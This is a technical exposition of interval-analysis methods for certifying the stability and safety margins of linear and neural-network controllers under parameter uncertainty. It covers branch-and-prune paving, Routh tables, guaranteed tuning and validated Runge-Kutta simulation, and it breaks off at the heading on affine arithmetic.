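# Interval methods for certifying safety margins of learned controllers under parameter uncertainty

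## Interval arithmetic, parameter boxes and the three verdicts

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its motors, valves or control surfaces. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and they call the plant and controller acting on each other the closed loop. They usually check a controller on a mathematical model of the plant before they try it on the real one, and the model contains numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the mass of a loaded car, the friction of a wet road, or the gain of an actuator (how much force a given command produces). Interval methods represent each uncertain number as an interval and compute lower and upper bounds on the result that hold for all values in those intervals.

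The methods were developed for models simple enough to write as a formula. A learned controller is a control law, usually a neural network, whose weights are set by training rather than derived by hand. No one can tell by inspecting these weights how much extra mass the closed loop tolerates, so it has to be computed.

### Testing points and proving ranges

A simulation shows how the closed loop behaves at only one set of parameter values. Suppose a car's mass lies somewhere between 900 and 1,300 kilograms. An engineer can simulate the closed loop at 900, 950, 1,000 kilograms and so on, but these runs don't prove anything about its behaviour at 972 kilograms, even though it probably resembles the behaviour at 950 and 1,000. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, raise this objection to both random sampling and regular grids, because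 either method may miss a very small part of the parameter space however long the computer runs.

As controllers get better and their failure probability nears zero, random sampling also needs more and more simulations to estimate that probability accurately (Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*). A probability may also be the wrong measure when a parameter is an unknown constant, such as the mass of a particular car on a particular day, because ignorance about a constant does not make it random. *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of Polynomial Systems* (Crespo, Giesy and Kenny, 2012) gives a small example in which a random number between 0 and 1 is added to an unknown constant between 0 and 1. The chance that the sum exceeds 1.5 is anything from 0 to one half, depending on the constant. Treating the constant as random too gives a single figure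 in between, which hides the worst case.

*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) provides both an algebraic certificate and simulations for a neural network trained to imitate a PID controller (a classical feedback law with three gains). The plant has three states, and its coefficients are known only to within intervals. The certificate covers the whole range of coefficients. For the case that combines this uncertainty with a time delay, the simulations draw five plants and five delays at random and start each system from ten initial conditions. The fifty resulting curves illustrate the certificate, but no number of simulations could replace it.

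### Computing with intervals

Interval arithmetic is ordinary arithmetic on endpoints. For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d]:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.

For example, [−1, 3] + [2, 5] = [1, 8], and [−1, 3] × [2, 5] = [−5, 15]. Subtraction pairs opposite endpoints, because the smallest possible difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second one, so [−1, 3] − [2, 5] = [−6, 1]. Squares, sines and exponentials also have interval versions, which account for any turning points inside the interval as well as its endpoints. The square of [−1, 3] is [0, 9] because the interval contains zero, where the square is smallest.

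Computers store a limited number of digits, so they often cannot store an interval's endpoints exactly. Interval software therefore rounds outward, the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up. With three decimals, the interval from 2/3 to 4/3 becomes [0.666, 1.334]. Rounding to the nearest number would give [0.667, 1.333], which leaves out some values at each end and so is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value.

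Chaining these operations together gives an inclusion function, a calculation on intervals whose result contains every value that the original function takes on them. In symbols, F is an inclusion function for f if f(X) ⊆ F(X) for every interval X, where f(X) is the set of values f takes on X. The simplest one, the natural inclusion function, replaces each variable in the formula with an interval and each ordinary operation with its interval version. The result always contains the true range but may be much wider, and the excess is called overestimation.

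Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of a formula in which a variable occurs more than once, because it treats each occurrence as a separate variable. This is called the dependency problem. The standard example is x − x for x in [0, 1], which is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Smaller intervals reduce the overestimate. For x in [0, 0.5] the result is [−0.5, 0.5], and if [0, 1] is cut into a hundred equal pieces, each piece gives [−0.01, 0.01]. More generally, the natural inclusion function of a formula built from continuous elementary operations is convergent, meaning that the width of its result goes to zero as the width of the box does. It also gives the exact range when each variable occurs only once.

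Jaulin (2012), in *Interval Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, applies the natural inclusion function to x² + 2x + 4 on [−3, 4] and gets [−2, 28], where the true range is [3, 28]. Rewriting the formula as (x + 1)² + 3 leaves a single x and gives [3, 28] exactly. Few functions of practical interest allow that trick, so people have devised other inclusion functions. The centred form takes the value at the midpoint and adds an interval bound on the slope times the distance from the midpoint. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny's 2012 framework uses the Bernstein expansion, which rewrites a polynomial over a box so that its smallest and largest coefficients bound its values. Here are all three on the same polynomial, once on the wide interval and once on a narrow one around its minimum:

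| | x in [−3, 4] | x in [−1.1, −0.9] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [3, 28] | [3, 3.01] |
| Natural | [−2, 28] | [2.61, 3.41] |
| Centred | [−29.75, 40.25] | [2.98, 3.02] |
| Bernstein | [−7, 28] | [2.99, 3.01] |

On the wide interval, the naive method gives the tightest bounds of the three, and the centred form is nearly useless. On the narrow interval, the Bernstein expansion gives the tightest bounds and the naive method gives by far the loosest. The best choice therefore depends on how small the boxes will get, and some software offers more than one method. *Kodiak*, a C++ library maintained by Marco Feliu and Aaron Dutle, has both interval arithmetic and Bernstein bounds. Splitting the box can reduce the conservatism of interval arithmetic with repeated parameters, as the hundred pieces of [0, 1] show. Crespo and colleagues call this conservatism irreducible, which is fair only for a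 single box and a single formula.

A neural network is close to a worst case for the dependency problem. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every neuron in the first layer, and each layer feeds the next in the same way, so the same few variables recur thousands of times. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that finding the tightest possible bounds is generally intractable. The practical alternative is bound propagation, which passes guaranteed bounds on the input through the network layer by layer. The fastest version uses plain intervals. Others use linear functions that bound each neuron from above and below, geometric sets, or polynomials with error terms, which give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. When the closed loop runs over many time steps, overestimation also builds up from step to step, partly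 because of the wrapping effect.

### Sorting a parameter box

Let p stand for the list of uncertain parameters, and let f(p) be a number that is positive exactly when the closed loop meets its requirement. If a vehicle must keep two metres from an obstacle, for instance, f(p) could be its smallest distance during the run minus two. A parameter box P is a set of parameter values given by one interval for each parameter. An inclusion function F then yields one of three verdicts on the box:

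- Valid: the lower end of F(P) is above zero, so the requirement provably holds for all values in P.
- Invalid: the upper end of F(P) is zero or less, so the requirement provably fails for all of them.
- Undetermined: F(P) reaches both above zero and down to zero or below, and neither proof goes through.

One evaluation on the full range of parameters rarely settles anything. The remedy is branch-and-prune, an algorithm that tests a box, sets it aside if it gets a verdict, and otherwise cuts it up and tests the parts. Jaulin and Walter describe a version named SIVIA, for "set inversion via interval analysis". Set inversion means working backwards, from the outcomes that count as acceptable to the set of parameters that produce them. The steps are:

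1. Take a box from the list of boxes still to do, and compute F on it.
2. If the box is valid or invalid, store it with its verdict and return to step 1.
3. If it is undetermined and wider than a minimum width that the user has chosen, cut it in half across its longest side and put both halves on the list.
4. If it is undetermined and has reached the minimum width, store it as undetermined.

The algorithm stops when the list is empty, which always happens after a finite number of steps. It returns a paving, a collection of non-overlapping boxes with their verdicts. The true set of good parameters contains all the valid boxes and lies inside the union of the valid and undetermined boxes. Under mild technical conditions, these inner and outer approximations converge to the true set as the minimum width goes to zero. The "longest side" of a box is only meaningful after the parameters are scaled,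 because a mass in kilograms and a friction coefficient have no common unit.

The "branch" step splits boxes in half, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Pruning saves some of that work by shrinking a box without splitting it. Jaulin illustrates this with the equation z = x + y, where x is at most 5, y is at most 4 and z is at least 6. Since x + y cannot exceed 9, z lies in [6, 9]. Since y is at most 4, x must be at least 2, and by the same reasoning y must be at least 1. The three unbounded ranges have shrunk to [2, 5] for x, [1, 4] for y and [6, 9] for z. Jaulin calls this operation a contractor. If an engineer applies a contractor to the condition "the requirement fails", everything it removes is free of failures and therefore valid.

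A box can be undetermined for two reasons. The first is that it straddles the true boundary between good and bad parameters. For example, the bounds of f(x) = x − 0.3 on [0, 1] are exact because x occurs only once, but the box is still undetermined because some of its values pass and others fail. However many times the box is bisected, the piece that contains 0.3 stays undetermined. With two parameters, a line of small boxes along the boundary stays undetermined.

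The second cause is loose bounds. The polynomial x² + 2x + 4 never falls below 3, so the requirement that it be positive always holds, yet its natural bounds on [−3, 4] are [−2, 28] and the box is undetermined. Bisection does help here. After one cut the right half is valid, and two more cuts settle the rest. Looseness can also come from evaluating the parts of a logical condition separately. Jaulin's example is the condition "x is at most 7 or x is at least 6", which every number satisfies. On the box [5, 8], each part is true for some values and false for others, so a test that evaluates them separately returns "undetermined".

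Evaluating f at a few points helps distinguish the causes. If one point in the box passes and another fails, the box straddles the boundary, and tighter bounds will not give a definite verdict for it. If every tested point passes, the cause is still undetermined.

### Disturbances, starting states and quantifiers

Besides the parameters p, a closed-loop run depends on the plant's initial state and on gusts, bumps and sensor noise. Let w stand for these additional inputs, let W be the box of values that the requirement allows for, and write f(p, w). The quantifiers "for all" and "there is" must now be applied correctly to p and w.

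A box P is valid if f(p, w) > 0 for every p in P and every w in W. One interval evaluation over P and W together can prove this. P is invalid if for every p in P there is some w in W with f(p, w) ≤ 0. One such w is enough to rule out a parameter value because the controller must survive every permitted disturbance. To prove P invalid, one can fix w and bound f over P alone. If the upper bound is zero or less, that disturbance causes a violation for every p in P. Splitting P handles cases where different parameter values need different disturbances. Jaulin's notes give a search procedure that, in this setting, tries the midpoint of W as the fixed w, discards the parts of W where no violation is possible, splits the rest, and stops without a verdict when the pieces of W become narrower than P. If it discards all of W, it has proved P valid.

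Three statements about a parameter box P are easily confused, though they differ greatly in strength. "The calculation did not prove P safe" may be true only because the bounds are loose. "P contains a parameter value that fails under some disturbance" is a fact about the plant model and rules out a valid verdict, but nearly all of P may still be safe. "P is invalid" means that every parameter value in P fails. Authors who report the parameter region they could not certify have usually established only the first statement, and a reader who mistakes it for the third will think the controller is worse than anyone has shown.

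A test for invalidity can also be too strict. If the algorithm declares a box invalid only when all parameter values in it fail under all disturbances, then any value that passes under some disturbances and fails under others stays undecided, however small the boxes get. Desrochers and Jaulin (2017) study this problem in *Thick set inversion* and call the undecided region the penumbra. In their first example, a point in the plane passes if its squared distance from a second point is at most 4, and the second point may lie anywhere in the unit square. The point (0.5, 0.5) passes for every position of the second point, so it is in the clear zone. The point (4, 4) always fails, so it is in the dark zone. The point (2.5, 0.5) passes for some positions and fails for others. Such points form a broad band between the clear and dark zones, and classical interval algorithms spend most of their time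 there, testing tiny boxes that can never be decided.

Desrochers and Jaulin add a test for proving that a box lies inside the penumbra. They describe the result as a thick set, a set known only to lie between an inner and an outer bound. The test saves time and, more importantly, separates boxes in the penumbra, which reflect real uncertainty about the inputs, from boxes that remain undetermined because of the limits of the computation. If the requirement is safety under every disturbance, the penumbra counts as invalid along with the dark zone.

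Other questions in control combine the quantifiers differently. Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, compute inner and outer approximations for sets such as the states that a plant can reach for every disturbance, given a suitable starting state and control input. Once training has fixed the controller, the network determines the input, so the quantifier "there is a control input" drops out. An existential quantifier returns in design, where the question is whether some setting of the gains works for all parameters. Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*, call the set of all such settings the robust design space. General-purpose solvers for these formulas are still at an early stage. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026)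 lists "or" conditions, controller synthesis and better ways to subdivide parameters as future work.

### The safety margin

A paving shows which parameters are good. Engineers often want one number as well: how far can the parameters drift from their nominal values, in every direction allowed, before the requirement can fail? Crespo and colleagues give this a precise form in their parametric safety margin. Let p̄ be the nominal parameters, and choose for each parameter i a half-width mᵢ that reflects how uncertain it is. The box with scale α contains all p with |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ α·mᵢ for every i. At α = 0 it is the nominal point alone. Let it grow, keeping its proportions, until it touches the first parameter value that violates the requirement. The scale at which this happens is the margin:

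α* = the minimum, over all violating p, of the largest of the ratios |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| / mᵢ.

In NASA's terminology, α* is the critical similitude ratio, and the parametric safety margin is α* multiplied by the length of the vector m, which restores the units. The ratio alone is easier to interpret when m combines quantities such as masses in kilograms and friction coefficients. Both measures depend on the proportions the analyst chose for the box, so margins from different studies are comparable only if the boxes have the same shape.

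A car has a nominal mass of 1,100 kilograms and a nominal friction coefficient of 0.8, with half-widths of 100 kilograms and 0.1. The box with α = 1.5 covers masses from 950 to 1,250 kilograms and friction from 0.65 to 0.95. If valid boxes cover all of it, the margin is at least 1.5. If a simulation at 1,280 kilograms and friction 0.7 ends in a violation, that point is 1.8 half-widths from the nominal mass and 1.0 from the nominal friction. The larger ratio counts, so the margin is at most 1.8. Strictly, this upper bound also requires proving the violation with validated simulation, which computes sets guaranteed to contain the true solution. The true margin then lies between 1.5 and 1.8, and undetermined boxes account for the gap.

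Crespo, Kenny and Giesy compute their margin by numerical optimisation, searching for the nearest violating point. When f is nonlinear, the search can settle on a local optimum, a violating point that is not the nearest. The reported margin is then too large, which is the dangerous direction of error. They acknowledge that the method cannot give absolute guarantees and that spot checks inside the box only reduce the risk. Still, any violating point the search finds gives a valid upper bound on the margin, so the search pairs well with valid boxes, which bound the margin from below.

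The lower bound on the margin depends on the box nearest to the nominal point that was not found valid. A paving can be 99 per cent valid by volume and still certify almost no margin if one undetermined box sits next to the nominal point. The remedy depends on why that box is undetermined. If it straddles the true boundary, the controller is fragile there and needs changing, but if the bounds are loose, the controller may be fine and the analyst needs smaller boxes or a better inclusion function.

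## Certifying the stability margin of a linear controller

Control engineers first applied interval methods to linear systems, where a short list of inequalities determines whether the closed loop is stable. A linear closed loop obeys a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and its behaviour depends on the roots of the equation's characteristic polynomial. Each root r contributes a motion that grows or shrinks like e^(rt). The loop is stable, meaning that every disturbance dies away, exactly when all the roots have negative real parts.

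A computer can find the roots of the characteristic polynomial when its coefficients are numbers. When the coefficients contain uncertain parameters, the roots depend on those parameters, and there is no general formula for them from degree five upward. The nineteenth-century Routh test determines stability without computing the roots. It combines the coefficients into a table, and the loop is stable if and only if all entries in the table's first column have the same sign. Walter and Jaulin (1994), in *Guaranteed Characterization of Stability Domains via Set Inversion*, built this table with symbolic parameters. The sign condition then becomes a list of inequalities in the parameters, which branch-and-prune can use to sort parameter boxes into valid, invalid and undetermined ones.

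*A Survey of Applications of Interval Analysis to Robust Control*, by Vehí, Ferrer and Sainz, traces the stability problem for uncertain coefficients back to Faedo in 1953, and the first explicit use of interval arithmetic on it to Misra in 1989. Misra filled in the Routh table with intervals instead of numbers. The resulting intervals were wider than the true ranges of the entries, so a positive first column proved stability, but a failed test was inconclusive. Splitting the box of uncertain coefficients into smaller boxes removes much of this excess width, as a small example shows.

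### A worked example

Take the plant p/(s+1)³, which could describe three identical tanks in a row, each feeding the next. Its gain p is nominally 1 but uncertain. The controller is 2 + 0.8/s, a PI controller: its command is twice the current error plus 0.8 times the accumulated error. The closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

s(s+1)³ + p(2s + 0.8) = s⁴ + 3s³ + 3s² + (1 + 2p)s + 0.8p.

The first two rows of the Routh table hold the coefficients, taken alternately. Each later entry comes from the two rows above it. For the first entry of the third row, multiply 3 by 3, subtract 1 times (1 + 2p), and divide by 3, which gives (8 − 2p)/3. The same rule fills in the rest:

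| Row | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| s⁴ | 1 | 3 | 0.8p |
| s³ | 3 | 1 + 2p | |
| s² | (8 − 2p)/3 | 0.8p | |
| s¹ | g(p)/(8 − 2p) | | |
| s⁰ | 0.8p | | |

Here g(p) = (8 − 2p)(1 + 2p) − 7.2p = 8 + 6.8p − 4p². The first column starts with 1, so every entry has to be positive. That requires p > 0, p < 4 and g(p) > 0, and the last condition holds between p = −0.8 and p = 2.5. As the gain rises from 1, the condition g(p) > 0 therefore fails first. At p = 2.5 the loop oscillates with constant amplitude at √2 radians per second.

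An interval program evaluates g in its original form on boxes, which in one dimension are intervals, without being given the value 2.5. On [1, 2] the factor 8 − 2p lies in [4, 6], 1 + 2p in [3, 5] and 7.2p in [7.2, 14.4], so the bounds on g are [12, 30] − [7.2, 14.4] = [−2.4, 22.8]. The table shows the search from there. Its last two columns give the rise in gain above the nominal value that the program has certified so far, and the smallest rise it has proved too large.

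| Box | Bounds on g | Verdict | Certified rise | Proved too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | [−2.4, 22.8] | undetermined | 0 | – |
| [1, 1.5] | [4.2, 16.8] | valid | 0.5 | – |
| [1.5, 2] | [1.6, 14.2] | valid | 1 | – |
| [3, 4] | [−28.8, −3.6] | invalid | 1 | 2 |
| [2, 3] | [−11.6, 13.6] | undetermined | 1 | 2 |
| [2, 2.5] | [−3, 9.6] | undetermined | 1 | 2 |
| [2.5, 3] | [−9.6, 3] | undetermined | 1 | 2 |
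| [2, 2.25] | [1.3, 7.6] | valid | 1.25 | 2 |
| [2.75, 3] | [−8.6, −2.3] | invalid | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The box [1, 2] is undetermined only because the bounds are loose. Every gain in it is safe, and the true range of g over the box is [5.6, 10.8]. Cutting the box once fixes this. Completing the square also works, because the form 10.89 − 4(p − 0.85)² gives the exact range and makes [1, 2] valid at the first attempt. The box [2, 3] straddles the true boundary at 2.5, so each further round of cuts only halves the undetermined stretch on either side of it. The certified rise goes to 1.375, then 1.4375, and approaches 1.5 without reaching it.

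The example so far covers only increases in the gain. If the gain may also fall, the condition p > 0 also matters, because a plant with zero gain does not respond to its controller. In a box that grows equally in both directions from p = 1, the first failure is at p = 0, so the margin is 1, not 1.5.

Stability alone is also a weak requirement, because a loop with a gain of 2.49 takes a very long time to settle. *Interval analysis with application to robust control of linear systems*, a lecture by Jaulin (2024), uses the same tools to test a stronger requirement, δ-stability. A polynomial P(s) is δ-stable if P(s − δ) is stable, which means that every motion decays at least as fast as e^(−δt). To test this, one substitutes s − δ for s, computes the new coefficients and builds a Routh table as before. For δ = 0.1, the decisive condition in the tank example becomes 2.986 + 5.232p − 4p² > 0. This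 holds only up to a gain of about 1.74, so requiring even this modest decay rate reduces the permitted rise in gain from 1.5 to 0.74.

### Fewer conditions, and a direct search for the margin

A single inequality decided the upper limit because of a theorem that Frazer and Duncan published in 1929, which Piazzi and Visioli use in *A Toolbox for Computing the Stability Margin of Uncertain Systems*. Suppose the nominal loop is stable and the coefficients vary continuously with the parameters. The roots then move continuously, so the loop can only lose stability when a root reaches the imaginary axis. A real root reaches it at zero, which makes the constant coefficient zero. A complex pair reaches it at ±iω, where the two roots sum to zero. This makes the Hurwitz determinant of order n − 1 zero, because that determinant, which is computed from the coefficients, equals the product of the sums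 of all pairs of roots, up to sign. Whatever the degree, it is therefore enough to check that neither of these two quantities reaches zero anywhere in a box around the nominal point. In the tank example they are 0.8p and g(p).

Piazzi and Visioli's stability margin is the ratio α* from the previous section, with stability as the requirement. Once their algorithm has certified a box at one scale, it tests only the shell between that box and a larger one, rather than paving the whole parameter space. It divides the shell into 2q boxes, where q is the number of parameters. If it finds a parameter value that violates a condition, it searches along the straight line back to the nominal point for a closer violation, which lowers the upper bound on the margin.

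The test case has three parameters and the polynomial s⁴ + p₁³p₂s³ + p₁²p₂²p₃s² + p₁p₂³p₃²s + p₃³, with nominal values 1.4, 1.5 and 0.8 and half-widths 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The toolbox bounded the margin between 1.086 and 1.093 in 73.5 seconds. A version of the centred form took slightly longer and gave 1.089 to 1.097. Both intervals are correct, so the margin lies between 1.089 and 1.093. A reader can check this by hand, because the decisive condition reduces to p₁⁴p₂⁴ − p₁⁴ − p₂⁴p₃ > 0 after division by common factors. Near the nominal point, the worst case is the corner with low p₁, low p₂ and high p₃, where the condition fails once the half-widths are scaled by about 1.09.

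Some boxes need no splitting. Jaulin's lecture treats a motorbike moving at one metre per second, with a steering controller and five uncertain parameters, each known to within ±0.2. The characteristic polynomial has degree three, and the loop is stable if the four entries in the first column of the Routh table have the same sign. Jaulin proves this with contractors, but plain interval arithmetic on the full box is enough to show that all four are negative. The leading coefficient, p₄ + p₃p₅, comes close to zero. Its range is [−2.04, −0.04], and these bounds are exact because each parameter occurs once. If all five intervals grew by about 4.5 per cent, the box would contain parameter values that make the loop unstable. The margin, in units of the stated uncertainty, is therefore at least 1 and at most about 1.044.

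### Unstable regions inside stable ones

With one parameter, the gains that keep the loop stable often form a single stretch, and an engineer could find its ends by trial. Two parameters already allow worse. The standard example, due to the control theorist Jürgen Ackermann, is the polynomial

s³ + (p₁ + p₂ + 2)s² + (p₁ + p₂ + 2)s + 2p₁p₂ + 6p₁ + 6p₂ + 2 + r²,

where r is a fixed number. For positive parameters, the only Routh condition that can fail is (p₁ − 1)² + (p₂ − 1)² > r². The unstable parameters fill a disc of radius r around the point (1, 1), with stable ones on every side. All four corners of the square from 0 to 2 are stable when r = 0.5, so a test of the extreme cases would pass.

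Vehí and colleagues also take r = 0, where the disc shrinks to a single point that a grid or random sample would almost certainly miss. The interval paving keeps an undetermined box around this point at every resolution, although it does not classify the point as unstable. It would be a mistake to remove the box, even though it may look like a flaw in a paving that is otherwise all valid.

The region of possible parameters need not be a box either. Engineers often estimate parameters from measurements, and the values that agree with the data within the measurement error can form an irregular shape. *Proving set inclusion via intervals* (Jaulin and Burger, 1999) tests directly whether such a set lies inside the stable region. The search discards a box if it is entirely stable or if none of its values agree with the data. If the midpoint of a box agrees with the data but is unstable, the search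 ends, because the set does not lie inside the stable region.

The first case is a discrete-time model with two parameters and five measurements. With an error bound of 0.302 on each measurement, the algorithm proved in 7.2 seconds, using 2,455 boxes, that every model consistent with the data is stable. With a bound of 0.303, it found a consistent model that is unstable, so the largest error bound that guarantees stability lies between these two values. With twenty measurements and a bound of 0.302, the proof needed only 999 boxes because the additional data left fewer parameter values to check.

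### Guaranteed tuning

All these calculations take the controller as given. In *Guaranteed Tuning, with Application to Robust Control and Motion Planning*, Jaulin and Walter (1996) instead design the controller by searching for one set of gains that works for every plant in a given box. They seek a c such that f(c, p) > 0 for every p in the box, where c lists the gains, p lists the plant parameters, and f collects the Routh conditions and any other requirements that an engineer can write as inequalities. Because the algorithm needs to find only one such c rather than map all of them, it can handle more gains than a paving could.

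It works through a queue of gain boxes, largest first, and tries two things on each:

1. It fixes the gains at the centre of the box and tries to prove that they work for every plant, splitting the plant box where necessary. If the proof succeeds, the search is over.
2. It fixes a single plant, at the centre of a plant box, and tries to prove that no gains in the gain box work for it. If so, it discards the gain box.

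If neither attempt succeeds before the pieces of the plant box become narrower than the gain box, it cuts the gain box in half and puts both halves at the back of the queue.

The tank example illustrates both steps. Let the controller be k₁ + k₂/s, and let the plant gain p lie anywhere in [1, 2]. The decisive condition is now (8 − pk₁)(1 + pk₁) > 9pk₂, together with pk₁ < 8 and pk₂ > 0. If the algorithm tries k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 0.8, the boxes [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2] are both valid, which proves that this controller works for every plant. If the algorithm tries a gain box with k₁ between 6 and 8, the single plant p = 1.5 makes pk₁ at least 9. This violates pk₁ < 8 for every k₂, so the algorithm discards the whole box.

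Jaulin and Walter's own example is harder. The plant's damping coefficient, time constant, natural frequency and gain are each uncertain by 5 per cent. The time constant is negative, so the plant is unstable without control. The algorithm searches all PID controllers whose three gains lie between −10 and 10. On a 1990s desktop computer, it took ten seconds to find a controller that provably stabilises the plant for all parameter values within these uncertainties.

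They also prove that if some setting of the gains works, the algorithm finds one after finitely many steps. If no setting works, and none would even if the requirements were very slightly looser, the algorithm proves that none works. It can run forever only in the borderline case where some gains just touch the limits and none clear them. They estimate that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of gains and the number of plant parameters.

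### How the cost grows

Jaulin and Burger measured this growth on a polynomial whose n coefficients are all uncertain, with nominal value (s + 1)ⁿ and deviations of up to 0.24. The proof took 0.02 seconds for one parameter, 0.2 seconds for four and 1.1 seconds for eight. These times are short, but Jaulin and Burger interpreted the trend as exponential. In their 1993 paper, Jaulin and Walter had described problems of realistic size as having fewer than ten parameters.

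Ravanbod, Noll and Apkarian point out in *Branch and Bound Algorithm with Applications to Robust Stability* that computing the stability margin is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows steeply with problem size in the worst case. Their method also splits boxes but does not use interval arithmetic. It uses a fast local optimiser to find bad parameter values early and a conservative stability test to discard boxes, and they report promising results on 116 test problems. So typical problems can be much easier than the worst ones, whichever kind of bound the search uses.

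If each coefficient of the polynomial varies independently in its own interval, a theorem of Kharitonov reduces the stability test for the infinite family to four polynomials built from the endpoints. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* (Katsamaki and Rouillier, 2026) compares this test with a direct interval calculation on (s + 1)⁶. When every coefficient varies by 12.5 per cent, the interval calculation leaves three signs undecided, and extra precision does not resolve them. Testing Kharitonov's four polynomials proves that the whole family is stable at 12.5 per cent but not at 25 per cent. Physical parameters, however, rarely make the coefficients vary independently. The gain p in the tank example appears in two of them. The interval approach can handle this dependence, as it can any formula a computer can evaluate.

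### Certified computation in 2026

Katsamaki and Rouillier also show that rounding alone can spoil a stability test, even when no parameter is uncertain. Their example, (s² + as + 1)⁵ with a = 2⁻¹⁰, is stable, but its roots lie so near the imaginary axis that a standard root finder in double precision classifies it as unstable. Interval arithmetic at the same precision determines only four of the ten signs the test needs. At four times the precision, it determines all ten correctly. An undetermined verdict can therefore come from too little precision, as well as from loose bounds or a parameter range that straddles the stability boundary, and it is then easily fixed by raising the precision.

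They then pave the stable PI gains for 1/(s+1)³, the plant of the worked example at its nominal gain. They start from a box around a gain setting known to be stable, compute the four roots of the closed loop approximately, and apply a theorem of Kantorovich instead of the Routh table. The theorem guarantees that an exact root lies within a computable distance of each approximate one if a certain constant is at most 1. A box is valid if the test gives four separate discs, all in the left half of the complex plane, for every pair of gains in the box. The algorithm then moves to the neighbouring boxes.

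The valid boxes cover 88 per cent of the exact stable region. Part of the remainder lies along the true boundary, as in any paving, and the rest lies along a curve inside the region where two roots coincide. The loops on that curve are stable, but the test fails there because it requires the roots to be separated. The Routh table gives the whole region as k₂ > 0 and (8 − k₁)(1 + k₁) > 9k₂, and coinciding roots cause no trouble. The missing 12 per cent therefore reflects the choice of test more than the difficulty of the problem, although the root test also locates the roots.

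Katsamaki and Rouillier's other example with uncertain data concerns optimal control. For a linear plant, the controller that minimises a quadratic cost comes from the one solution of a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, that stabilises the loop. The plant in the example has two states, and the four entries of its matrix are uncertain. A single Kantorovich test for each solution covers deviations of up to about 0.0008, or 0.002 after rescaling the equations. For an uncertainty of 1 per cent, they cut the parameter box into 625 sub-boxes and proved in about a second that the stabilising solution persists in all of them. This corresponds to five pieces along each of the four entries (5⁴ = 625). A plant with three states has nine entries, so the same division would make almost two million boxes.

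This result is weaker than guaranteed tuning. It shows that every plant in the box has a stabilising optimal controller, but the controller may differ from plant to plant. An engineer who must choose one controller before knowing the plant needs guaranteed tuning.

### What a neural network changes

Linear controllers are easy to certify largely because the Routh table reduces a question about behaviour over infinite time to a few formulas, which a program can evaluate without simulation. A closed loop that contains a neural network is in general nonlinear and has no characteristic polynomial. Near an equilibrium, one can replace a smooth network by its slopes at that point, which are constants, and apply the Routh test to the result. This proves stability for sufficiently small disturbances but does not establish how small they must be.

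The formulas are also short. Splitting [1, 2] once was enough to overcome the overestimation of g(p), but the dependency problem is far worse in a network, where we can't complete the square.

The number of uncertain plant parameters, however, need not change. Training fixes the weights, so they are known constants however many there are, and the three-tank plant still has one uncertain gain when a network controls it. The extra dimensions come from the starting state. A stable linear loop settles from any starting state, so the Routh test doesn't depend on one. A nonlinear loop may settle from one state and diverge from another, so a certificate must specify the set of starting states it covers, and each state variable that can vary adds an interval to the calculation.

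## Tuning a car's cruise control with validated simulation

An engineer can't build a Routh table for a nonlinear closed loop but can still simulate it. Validated simulation covers whole ranges of parameters and bounds its own numerical error, so it can serve as a proof.

In *Tuning PI controller in non-linear uncertain closed-loop systems with interval analysis*, Alexandre dit Sandretto, Chapoutot and Mullier (2015) used validated simulation in a branch-and-prune search for the gains of a car's cruise control. They wrote that, to their knowledge, interval methods for robust control had considered only linear systems, but Rauh, Minisini and Hofer (2009), in *Verification Techniques for Sensitivity Analysis and Design of Controllers*, had already combined interval simulation with controller design for a nonlinear model of a wastewater plant. The cruise control is the better example to learn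 from because its linear version has an exact solution that readers can check the results against.

### Enclosing one step

An ordinary solver moves forward in small time steps. Euler's method, the simplest, adds the step length h times the current slope. Runge-Kutta methods sample the slope at several points in each step and combine the samples, which makes the error much smaller. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot (2016), in *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*, turn any method of this family into a validated one. Each step has two phases:

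1. Find a box that contains the solution throughout the step. The solver guesses a box R and computes [y] + [0, h] × f(R), where [y] is the set at the start of the step and f gives the slope. If the result lies inside R, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the solution exists and stays in R for the whole step.
2. Apply the Runge-Kutta formula to [y] and add a bound on the truncation error, the difference between the formula's result and the exact solution. This error depends on derivatives of the solution at some unknown moment during the step. R contains the solution at every moment, so bounding the derivatives over R is enough.

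If the first phase fails or the error bound is too large, the solver halves the step and tries again.

For the equation x′ = −x, with x starting anywhere in [0, 1] and h = 0.5, we can guess R = [−1, 1.5]. The slopes on R lie in [−1.5, 1], so the first phase gives [0, 1] + [0, 0.5] × [−1.5, 1] = [−0.75, 1.5], which lies inside R. This enclosure is crude, since the true solutions never leave [0, 1], but the solver uses it only to bound the error term. For Euler's method, that term is h²/2 times the second derivative, which here equals x, so the error lies between −0.094 and 0.188.

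Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues use Euler's method to show how the dependency problem affects a simulation. For the equation x′ = −x and a step size of 0.5, each step computes x + 0.5 × (−x). Because x appears twice, plain interval arithmetic turns the starting interval [0, 1] into [−0.5, 1], although the exact range is [0, 0.5]. The interval widens even though every true solution shrinks. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5, so it exceeds 3,000 after twenty steps, at time 10.

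### Affine arithmetic

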